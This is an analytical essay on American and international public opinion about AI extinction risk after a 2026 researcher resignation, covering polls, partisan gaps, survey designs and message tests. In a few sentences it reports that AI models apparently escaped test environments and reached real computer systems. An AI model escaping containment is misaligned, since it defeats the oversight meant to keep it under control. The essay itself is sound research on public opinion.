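On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

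Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also safety researchers at the company, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Companies generally dispute what a departing critic says about them, so it was unusual for senior colleagues who were staying to agree with him.

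Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views on X within the week. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's very similar post in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first two days. The view count doesn't show how many Americans saw the post, since one user can account for several views and many users live outside the United States. Outside X, CBS, the BBC and the Guardian all covered Hubinger's estimate, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

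The episode seems especially useful for studying warnings because Leike and Coxon said much the same thing, but Coxon's post had about 18 times as many views. In Zaller's model, a warning has to reach people before they can accept or reject it. If lack of reach limited the effect of earlier warnings, opinion should have moved in September 2026.

Other events around that time could also have affected opinion. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing development. Americans were also turning against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 64% said building them rapidly was not a good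 thing and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. He dates the turn in opinion to February and March 2026, half a year before Coxon resigned.

Lichtenberg thinks this backlash helps explain why Coxon's post spread when earlier ones had not. He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for how a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones. If he is right, the post reached so many people partly because they were already worried, and a poll taken afterwards would measure that earlier worry together with any that Coxon and Hubinger added.

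### What the September polls can be compared with

The first big poll came within a week. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 adults by the London firm Public First for Politico, conducted from 13 to 15 September. Of the respondents, 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%.

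In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The ten-point difference between that poll and the newer one is not evidence of a rise, because the questions differ. A person who accepts Hubinger's 10% could reasonably call the risk moderate, or even significant, without calling the outcome likely. The older poll does show that about half of Americans already gave alarming answers eleven months before Coxon posted anything.

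Public First also found that about half of respondents believed AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say, while 26% thought such statements were marketing. Some commentators had accused Hubinger of marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This result alone doesn't show whether concern has changed.

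The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University in Connecticut. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, has one headline figure and one less noticed result. The headline is that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The less noticed result comes from a question that the Quinnipiac University Poll had already asked twice, most recently from 19 to 23 March:

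| Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good | 38% | 34% | 34% |

The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points in the year before March and then stopped rising. The margin of error in March was ±3.3 points. If it was similar in September, the true change between the two polls could range from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three, so a large rise after the warnings is unlikely. But this question asks about AI's effect on people's own daily lives, and a person can become much more afraid of extinction in ten years' time without changing her answer.

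The figures on concern from the two Quinnipiac polls are also not directly comparable, because the questions were different. In March, 80% of people said they were concerned about AI in general, which people can worry about for many reasons besides extinction. In September, 73% said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that a month of extinction headlines calmed people down.

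Pollsters reported rising concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on fieldwork from 18 to 21 September, clearly after the warnings. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also came out after that week of warnings. American data centres or party politics would be less likely to explain a rise in Britain. But Britons had also read about the models that broke out of their tests, and their worry about AI's "impact" may be about jobs.

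Attributing any of this to Coxon and Hubinger also requires estimating what would have happened without them, and the estimate depends heavily on the method. Gallup research published before Coxon's post had already found that the share of Americans expecting harm rose from 2025 to 2026. If an analyst assumes that opinion would otherwise have stayed flat, any rise counts as an effect of the warnings. If she assumes that Quinnipiac's earlier rise of a point a month would have continued, the September figure should have been about 61%, and the warnings appear to have reassured people, lowering the figure by 8 points. Hardly anyone would believe that, but the polls alone don't rule it out.

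Pew's question could eventually help, since its wording has stayed the same since 2022. Its latest fieldwork ended ten weeks before Coxon resigned.

### Why liberals grew more worried and conservatives did not

Concern about extinction has risen sharply among American liberals. Liberals were slightly less worried than conservatives in 2023, when 42% of them were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 45% of conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. A national average can hide much of this rise, because if three in ten adults are liberals and nobody else changed, a 19-point rise among liberals adds only about 6 points to the national figure.

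The September warnings can't explain the whole divergence, because part of it predates them. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked, without naming AI, whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. This poll compared parties rather than ideologies and used different wording, but the gap was in the same direction.

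Party leaders may influence opinion on AI. President Trump treats AI as an economic priority and has dismissed warnings about extinction, while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Zaller's theory predicts that attentive people on each side will follow their own leaders. But the parties' signals are not entirely clear. Cruz is a conservative, and so is Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, who moved over the summer to pause or restrict data centres. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. Jain found that few voters rank AI among their main issues, so many may not know where their party stands.

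A related explanation is that people worry more about national dangers when the party they oppose is in power. Joe Biden was president in 2023 and Donald Trump is now, which fits the rise among liberals. It doesn't fit the result for conservatives, who should have become less worried under a president they support but whose figure fell by only one point.

Events since 2023 may have made most people more concerned, while Trump's reassurance may have kept conservatives where they were. If so, conservatives' lack of change is what needs explaining. Independents offer a rough check, since neither party's leaders speak for them. In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In April, Fox News found that 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI. On both questions, independents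 are closer to Democrats than one would expect if the worry came mainly from Democratic leaders. This evidence is suggestive at best, because many independents lean towards one party.

Experience with AI might also play a part. YouGov (2026) found in March that 18% of people who call themselves very liberal use AI regularly, compared with 28% of the very conservative. Perhaps people who use chatbots every day fear them less. In April 2023, though, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Unless that relationship has changed, conservatives' greater use should have made them more worried than liberals. It is also possible that liberals use AI less because they already dislike it.

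Trust in scientists doesn't explain much of the difference in views on AI extinction risk. Walter and colleagues found that liberals' and conservatives' ratings of AI scientists moved closer together between 2024 and 2025, but the two groups ended up far apart on extinction.

Some of the change may come from a shift in who identifies as liberal. YouGov draws a new sample each time, and not everyone who calls themselves liberal in 2026 did so in 2023. If worried young adults have become more likely to use the label, the figure for liberals would rise even if nobody had become more worried.

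Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason and make decisions, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. This seems to contradict the whole pattern, but the measure covers 16 separate concerns, including inequality and the suffering of AI systems. Liberals and conservatives could score about the same overall and still disagree about extinction.

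YouGov could cheaply narrow the possible explanations by repeating its April 2023 questions, which covered AI and eight other possible causes of human extinction, including nuclear weapons and pandemics. If liberals had become more worried about all nine, the cause would probably be general gloom about the country or its government, whereas a rise in worry about AI alone would need an explanation that involves AI.

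### Surveys already in the field when a warning breaks

Some surveys take a week or more to complete, and occasionally a major event happens partway through. Researchers can then separate a warning's effect from that of months of other news by comparing people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. Political scientists call this the "unexpected event during survey" design. Researchers don't assign respondents to the two groups, but if the event came as a surprise, its timing can divide them almost at random.

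Suppose a pollster had asked 1,200 Americans about AI and extinction from 5 to 11 September 2026, and that 43% of the 600 who answered before Coxon's post were concerned, compared with 49% of the 600 who answered afterwards. The 6-point difference would have a margin of error of about ±5.6 points, so it would be just larger than chance usually produces. Data centres, job losses and the summer's escaped models would not explain it, because both groups had lived through those.

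The 6 points would average together people who had heard the warning and people who had not. If the pollster also asked, and 60% of the later group had heard it, the effect on those people would be

6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points

provided that the warning had no effect on the others. Unlike an experiment, this design measures what a real warning does to a population in which some people never notice it, which is the figure that matters for politics.

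Comparing people who answered a survey before a warning with those who answered after it can mislead. Keen volunteers tend to answer on the first day and busy people later, so the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the warning. Researchers can check this by comparing the groups' ages, education and politics. They can also split the early group at an arbitrary date. If concern rises between Saturday and Sunday, when nothing happened, the order of answering is probably the cause. Another check is to look at a question that the warning should not affect, such as worry about asteroids. A second event in the same week would also distort the comparison. Coxon's post and Hubinger's came so close together that this design could measure only their joint effect.

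Most polls are also too small to detect a 3-point effect, which takes about 2,100 respondents before the event and as many after it. Most have fewer than 2,100 in total. Pew's waves are large enough to detect a moderate effect, but each lasts only a week, and none of the collective statements of 2023 and 2025 came out during one.

Two American surveys were in the field in July 2026, when the AI companies' employees published their letter, so they could be used to compare opinion before and after it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes interviews with 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August. The sample is large, but the researchers filled quotas for age, gender, race and region. Quotas for people who are easy to recruit fill up first, so the late respondents may be quite different from the early ones.

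The other survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), ran from 16 June to 19 July with 1,320 adults. If a fifth of them answered after the letter, answers from before and after it would have to differ by about 9 points or more to stand out from chance. The letter followed reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment, so either survey might measure the reaction to the escape rather than to the letter.

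The same design could compare countries. Coxon's post was available everywhere on the same day, so a pollster who happened to be interviewing in Kenya and Germany that week could measure how opinion changed in each. The pollster would also need to ask people whether they had heard of the post. Otherwise, a smaller change in Kenya could mean either that Kenyans were harder to convince or that fewer of them had heard of it.

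## From worry to political priority and action

People can worry about a danger but rank other problems above it, and even those who rank it highly may not act on it. In late September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival, but most voters in the midterm elections five weeks later were focused on other issues.

### Worried voters with other priorities

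Most Americans say they want AI under tighter control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But respondents did not have to accept higher prices or vote for a candidate they disliked to get the policy.

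The Argument's poll of May and June 2026 made voters choose their top two issues. It found that 27% thought extinction from AI likely, 6% put AI in their top two, and only about 2% did both. By Jain's figures, about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Because of rounding, the 7% could be anywhere from 4% to 11%, but even at 11%, nearly nine in ten voters who thought extinction likely would have put two other issues first.

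Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI affecting their own lives. Voters in the same poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain also cites abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022 did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. If AI is similar, its low rank in June 2026 is a poor guide to its rank after a disaster.

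No pollster appears to have repeated The Argument's question since the warnings of September 2026. The nearest measure is an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC from 8 to 12 October. Of those surveyed, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote and 85% named the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

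AP-NORC let people name many issues, so its 35% for AI is not evidence of a rise from 6%. The shares for the economy, the cost of living (84%), health care (69%), the Iran war (64%) and AI add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of these five. About two-thirds still left AI out. When voters had to choose one most important issue at the election, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for AI and every other issue combined.

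Fearing something doesn't necessarily make it a voting issue. In a Chapman University survey published that October, Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of not having enough money for the future, as Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports. Yet in the AP-NORC survey, far more people named the cost of living than AI. Perhaps people vote on problems they think a politician can fix, or problems they face every week.

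AI seems to matter more to voters when it affects their neighbourhood. EconoTimes reports that 72% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and that 30% of registered voters told Gallup data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that large majorities of voters opposed having one locally. A politician who campaigns against a data centre may therefore win votes from people who have never thought about human extinction from AI.

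### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that if extinction is too remote to become a priority, campaigners might do better with another subject. They have a professional interest in the question. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on the risks of AI, one for the communications agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take extinction seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to do badly. But their June 2025 survey had already led them to recommend jobs and relationships as themes, and they present the message test as validation of that recommendation.

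On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans took the test, which ended the day before the Future of Life Institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence. The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and asked which would make the person most likely, and which least likely, to take action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

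Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each person was shown 60 messages and every message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking of these 18 messages is probably reliable. The ranking of themes is less reliable because each theme had only three messages. One message, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting reality, lowered the mental-health average. People picked the other two mental-health messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. A single clumsy sentence could have lowered the average for the extinction messages in a similar way.

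The messages about weapons did moderately well, although Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security helped these messages. AI that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction could also kill a great many people. The result may therefore count against talk of extinction more than against warnings of catastrophe in general.

The method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose, so they can't rate everything as important. But it measures only how messages compare with one another. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 10%. The extinction message would rank lower, even though it worked almost as well. If the figures were 0.2% and 0.1%, the ranking would be the same, but neither message would be much use. A comparison group that saw no message could have helped to distinguish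 these cases, but the test had none.

The test also asked people to predict their own behaviour. The claim that messages about jobs can mobilise the public therefore goes well beyond what the test showed, and some of the paper's other evidence points against it. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

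### Avoidance and fatalism

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. According to terror management theory, people minimise or reject reminders of death. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unreal. Finally, they engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives (the self-reference effect). The paper acknowledges that no direct experiment has shown these mechanisms at work in messages about AI.

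The paper counts *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public, even though it was full of reminders of death. This weakens the paper's case that avoidance of death matters. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that audiences in 1983 knew the images of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is reasonable, but it implies that people will face a deadly threat if it seems real to them. The self-reference effect would then explain most of the difference between nuclear war and AI, and avoidance of death would explain little of it.

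Survey experiments are badly suited to detecting avoidance, because they pay people to read things they might otherwise skip. Johanna's experiment with fearful and hopeful articles gives mixed hints. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which could be a mild form of rejection, but they also said they were more likely to look for further information. A better test would show people a page of headlines, including one about extinction, and record which stories they opened. It would support the theory if people who had just answered questions about their own death opened the extinction story less often than other participants.

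Fatalism could also keep people politically silent, but for a different reason. A fatalist believes the warning but thinks nothing she or her government does will make a difference. Some people talk about AI this way. In Seismic's research across five high-income countries, which included surveys and focus groups, respondents described AI and technological change as something that happens to them.

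It is less clear that fatalism explains the gap between worry and priority. Eight in ten Americans consider it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, so they probably don't think the government is powerless to do it. But people can want something badly without expecting to get it. Johanna's hopeful article seems to have raised support for regulation partly by persuading readers that regulation would work, which suggests that some of them had doubted it.

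Pollsters could test the fatalism explanation by asking people who think extinction is likely whether government action could prevent it, then comparing how those who say yes and those who say no rank AI as an issue. If 15% of those who said yes put AI in their top two issues, compared with 3% of those who said no, fatalism would be a plausible explanation. If both figures were around 7%, competition from rent and health care would be a better one.

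### Petitions, searches and other behaviour

The experiments on catastrophe warnings measured beliefs, policy preferences and intentions. None counted donations or calls to a representative, so the best evidence on behaviour comes from outside experiments.

Of the actions that have been counted, signing a public statement has drawn the most people. More than 134,000 people have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, over four times as many as signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Even if all of them were American adults, they would make up only about one in 2,000 of that population, whereas 27% of voters think extinction is likely. Many worried people have probably never seen the statement, so the gap doesn't show that they refused to sign. The growth in signatures also doesn't show that warnings created new activists, because people who were already worried are the most likely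 to sign.

Trippenbach and colleagues tracked AI-related searches from August 2021 to September 2025 using Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a phrase relative to other searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed low in absolute terms. Searches for "AI regulation" remained near zero until August 2025, then rose alongside searches for "AI suicide" as the press covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California.

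One boy's death apparently prompted more searches for AI regulation than a warning signed by the field's most famous scientists. This fits the idea that people respond to harm they can picture in their own family. Trippenbach and colleagues call the search data limited because news can briefly change searches without lasting political effect. Some people who search for "AI regulation" may also be students researching an essay. The data end a year before Coxon and Hubinger's warnings reached a far larger audience.

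An experiment could measure action directly by randomly assigning people to read a warning, then offering everyone a real petition or the chance to donate some of their study payment. It would have to be large, because few people act. Even if the warning raised the share who signed from 2% to 3%, an increase of half, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most experiments on AI warnings so far have had fewer participants than that in total.

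### Influence through legislators and journalists

Campaigners can reasonably reply to the evidence of public indifference that a warning can change policy by persuading a few hundred legislators, officials and journalists, even if most voters never hear of it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that supports this reply, showing that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public ranks low. They conclude that campaigners must raise the public's interest, because otherwise the technology lobby will win. But someone who thinks scientists can compete with lobbyists could use the same research to argue for appealing directly to legislators.

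Warnings seem to reach politicians, as Senator Ted Cruz's alarmed response to Coxon's post suggests. If congressional staff understood their voters, he had little electoral reason to speak up. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April only 6% of senior Capitol Hill staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be. Democratic and Republican staff gave nearly the same answers about AI.

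Even a senator who is frightened of AI may do nothing, because he loses little by ignoring it if few people vote on it, and companies that oppose regulation can fund his opponent if he acts. Trippenbach and colleagues note that the industry has set up several political funds to elect legislators inclined to avoid AI rules. Broad but shallow public support might help a legislator who already wants to act, since few constituents would object to safety standards, but it probably won't protect him from a well-funded campaign on another subject.

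Researchers could study how warnings influence legislators directly by comparing their speeches and bills before and after a warning, or by randomly choosing which offices receive a briefing from scientists. Public surveys would miss these effects, so unchanged poll results don't prove that a warning failed. But a campaigner who says a warning influenced legislators privately should be able to point to a bill, a vote or a changed position.

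### When worry goes with support for military AI

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found that people who were more afraid of AI were more supportive of its military use. They had expected the opposite, much as campaigners usually assume that people who fear AI will want less of it. Their data come from a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. All of these except China are high-income economies.

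Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated AI's benefits and its risks to society. The risk questions covered unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

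The table shows how much average support for the six uses differed between people one point apart on each attitude, after adjusting for the other attitudes and for country, age, gender and education. Each figure has a margin of error of about ±0.02.

| Attitude | Difference in support per extra point |
|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 |
| AI is a risk to society | +0.10 |
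| International rules and cooperation work | +0.10 |
| Machines must never make life-and-death decisions | −0.01 |

If two people have the same views on everything else but one rates AI's risks at 6 and the other at 2, the more worried person would be expected to support military AI more, by 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. Jungherr and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction. People who worried more also tended to be more supportive of the fully autonomous defence system, even though it was the least popular use in every country.

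One suggested explanation is that some people see a dangerous technology as one their country must not leave to its enemies. Others may just see AI as powerful, which would make both its risks and its military uses seem larger. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. A third possibility is that some respondents tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would create a positive link between almost any two ratings. That might also help explain why people with more faith in international rules were unexpectedly more supportive of military AI.

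The survey compared people who already differed in their worries, so it doesn't show that a warning would make anyone more supportive of military AI. Only a quarter of the risk score came from the question about humanity's existence, and people worried about losing their jobs may view military AI differently from people worried about extinction. Still, the result casts serious doubt on the assumption that fear leads naturally to restraint. A scientist who tells the public that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons may persuade some listeners that their own country needs it first. President Trump opposes a slowdown for a similar reason, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

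Americans don't seem to share his priorities. In the poll described by Ortutay and Sanders, slightly fewer than half considered competing with China highly important, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. People can also support both military AI and a treaty to limit it, as many have with nuclear weapons, because they want protection until other countries agree to stop. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same warning and telling a randomly chosen half that rival countries had accepted verified limits. If support for military AI was lower in that half than in the other, it was partly driven by worry about being left behind.

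## Concern about AI in richer and poorer countries

Most of the evidence so far comes from the United States, where people worry about AI more than almost anywhere else. Pollsters generally find less worry in lower-income countries, though Brazil is a large exception, and people in some rich countries worry surprisingly little. Nearly all of these polls are about AI in general, and very few pollsters have asked people outside high-income countries about a catastrophe.

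### What the large surveys found

In 2026 Pew Research Center surveyed 37 high- and middle-income countries. Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) describes concern as especially widespread in the high-income ones. *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (АПН, 2026), a Russian news agency's summary, reports that 53% of respondents in Australia, 52% in the United States and Brazil, and 50% in Canada felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Excited people outnumbered concerned ones in Ghana, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Israel and South Korea.

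In June 2026 the research firm Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, seven of them lower-income: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. The firm asked respondents whether AI would make society better or worse. According to GZERO Media (2026), answers were most negative on balance in the United States and Canada, followed by France, Britain and Germany. They were most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

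Ipsos asks people whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and, separately, whether they make them excited. Across 32 countries in 2026, an average of 50% said they were nervous and 51% said they were excited. In Britain, 62% were nervous and 29% were excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), which groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as the "more anxious anglophone countries".

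Gallup also polled 37 countries and published its results five days after Pew. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), whereas Pew had found more concern than excitement in most of its countries. Both results can be right, since someone may feel curious and hopeful about AI and still be uneasy about having more of it in daily life. The pollsters broadly agree on where worry is highest, and Gallup's own account singles out Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

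The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG compared "emerging" and "advanced" economies across 47 countries. People in emerging economies used AI more, trusted it more and were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, so emerging economies' younger populations can't fully explain them. But the emerging group includes some rich countries. Of the six countries that showed the pattern most strongly, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in the World Bank's high-income group. The other four were China, India, Nigeria and Egypt.

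The International Social Survey Programme, a network of research institutes, asked about particular uses of AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports its 2024 results from 29 countries. About six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with a robot performing surgery. Concern was highest in the Philippines, a lower-income country, on all three questions.

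| Survey | Sample and method | What it asked | High-income countries | Lower-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2026 | 37 countries; in 2025, mainly phone in richer countries and face to face in poorer ones | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | Concern highest in Australia, the US and Canada; low in Israel and South Korea | Concern high in Brazil; low in Ghana, Nigeria and Bangladesh |
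| Public First, June 2026 | More than 18,000 people in 15 countries | Whether AI will make society better or worse | US and Canada most negative | Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil most positive |
| Ipsos, 2026 | 32 countries, online | Whether AI products make people nervous or excited | Nervousness high in English-speaking countries | More excitement in Asia and Latin America |
| Gallup, 2026 | 37 countries | Positive and negative feelings about AI | Worry high in Western countries | Positive feelings usually ahead |
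| Melbourne and KPMG | 47 countries, online | Use, trust and acceptance | Lower in advanced economies | Higher in emerging economies |
| International Social Survey Programme, 2024 | 29 countries | Jobs, driverless cars and robot surgery | Japan and South Korea more comfortable with cars and surgery | Philippines most concerned |

Attitudes also differ much less between countries than within them. Bautista and colleagues found that country accounted for only 5–7% of the variation in attitudes. Suppose one country's average level of worry is one standard deviation above the mean of the national averages, and another's is one standard deviation below it. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random person from the first country would be more worried than a random person from the second about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries were identical.

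### Who has asked about catastrophe

None of the questions in the table measures fear of catastrophe, which may not rise and fall with general worry about AI. In the United States in 2023, older people were more concerned than younger people on Pew's question but less concerned about extinction. Countries could differ in the same way.

Pollsters have asked about AI catastrophe in very few countries. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* is a database of 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries, grouped by similarity. In August 2025, it had 13 questions about concern over extinction or catastrophic risk, from ten countries, and 12 about superintelligence and loss of control, also from ten countries. Another five questions, from two countries, asked how likely people thought extinction was. Together, these three groups made up less than 2% of the database.

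Academic research has much the same gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) was "almost absent" from the empirical ones. Of the papers, 28.3% covered the United States and 5.6% covered India, which has about four times as many people. Only about one in ten compared several countries.

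The British government commissioned a poll on AI safety in nine countries before its AI Safety Summit in 2023, which could have widened the evidence. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* lists Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan among the countries, and these five are all high-income.

The closest evidence on countries outside the high-income group comes from Public First's 15-country poll. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns, along with lost jobs and misuse, and many people said AI that "takes control" was a major source of anxiety. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. But GZERO Media gives these results for all 15 countries together, so they can't be used to compare how much Nigerians and Indonesians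 fear losing control with how much Canadians and Americans do.

China is another partial exception. In their survey on military AI, Jungherr and colleagues asked people there about threats to humanity's existence but combined the answers with views on other risks. Neither Public First nor Pew surveyed any country in the World Bank's low-income group, which covers the world's poorest countries.

In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), people worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and data privacy than about threats to the economy or human civilisation. Catastrophe may therefore be a secondary worry in many places, as it is even for most American voters who think it is likely.

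### How the method can produce the gap

Pollsters often use different methods in rich and poor countries, which makes it hard to tell a difference in opinion from a difference in method. For its 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center interviewed people by phone in 13 countries, all high-income, and face to face in ten, of which only Israel was high-income. In the United States and Australia, it surveyed standing panels, whose members mostly answer online. If people are more willing to admit worry online than to an interviewer in their home, Americans and Australians would appear more worried than Kenyans even if all three groups felt the same.

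Interview method is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because several countries don't fit the pattern. Brazilians were interviewed face to face, and about half were more concerned than excited. South Koreans answered by phone, like the French and the British, but only 16% were more concerned than excited. That was the lowest figure in the survey, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). India, where Pew interviewed people in person, was next lowest at 19%.

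Online surveys have a more serious problem. In a rich country almost everyone can join an online panel. In a poorer one, the members are mostly city dwellers with more schooling and regular internet access. Suppose that 45% of people in a rich country are concerned about AI, and that its online panel measures this accurately. In a poorer country, three adults in ten live in cities and are online, and 30% of them are concerned. Among the other seven in ten, 60% are concerned, perhaps because they expect machines to replace farm labour and see no benefit for themselves. The true national figure is

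0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 51%

A panel drawn only from the cities would put concern in the poorer country at 30%, 15 points below the rich country, when it is actually 6 points above. A larger sample would not correct this, because it would only measure city dwellers' views more precisely. Adjusting for age and education would not correct it either if young graduates in villages see AI differently from those in the capital.

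India shows how large this problem is. More than 80% of people there use AI at work, compared with 58% across all the countries surveyed, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). Yet only 14% of Indian adults told Pew in 2025 that they had heard a lot about AI, according to Tangermann's *Désabusé et Méfiant*. The two samples seem unlikely to describe the same population, even allowing that the questions differ and that people can use a tool at work without having heard much about it. The first figure probably describes office workers in Bengaluru much better than farmers in Bihar.

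Pew's in-person interviews could reach many people whom an online panel would miss, including rural Indians, and still found little concern. They also found little enthusiasm. In Bangladesh in 2026, 10% of people were more excited than concerned and even fewer were more concerned, so more than 80% must have said they felt both equally or given no opinion. Even in Nigeria, often the most optimistic country in these surveys, only 25% were more excited. Low concern in a poorer country can mean that most people have not yet formed a view.

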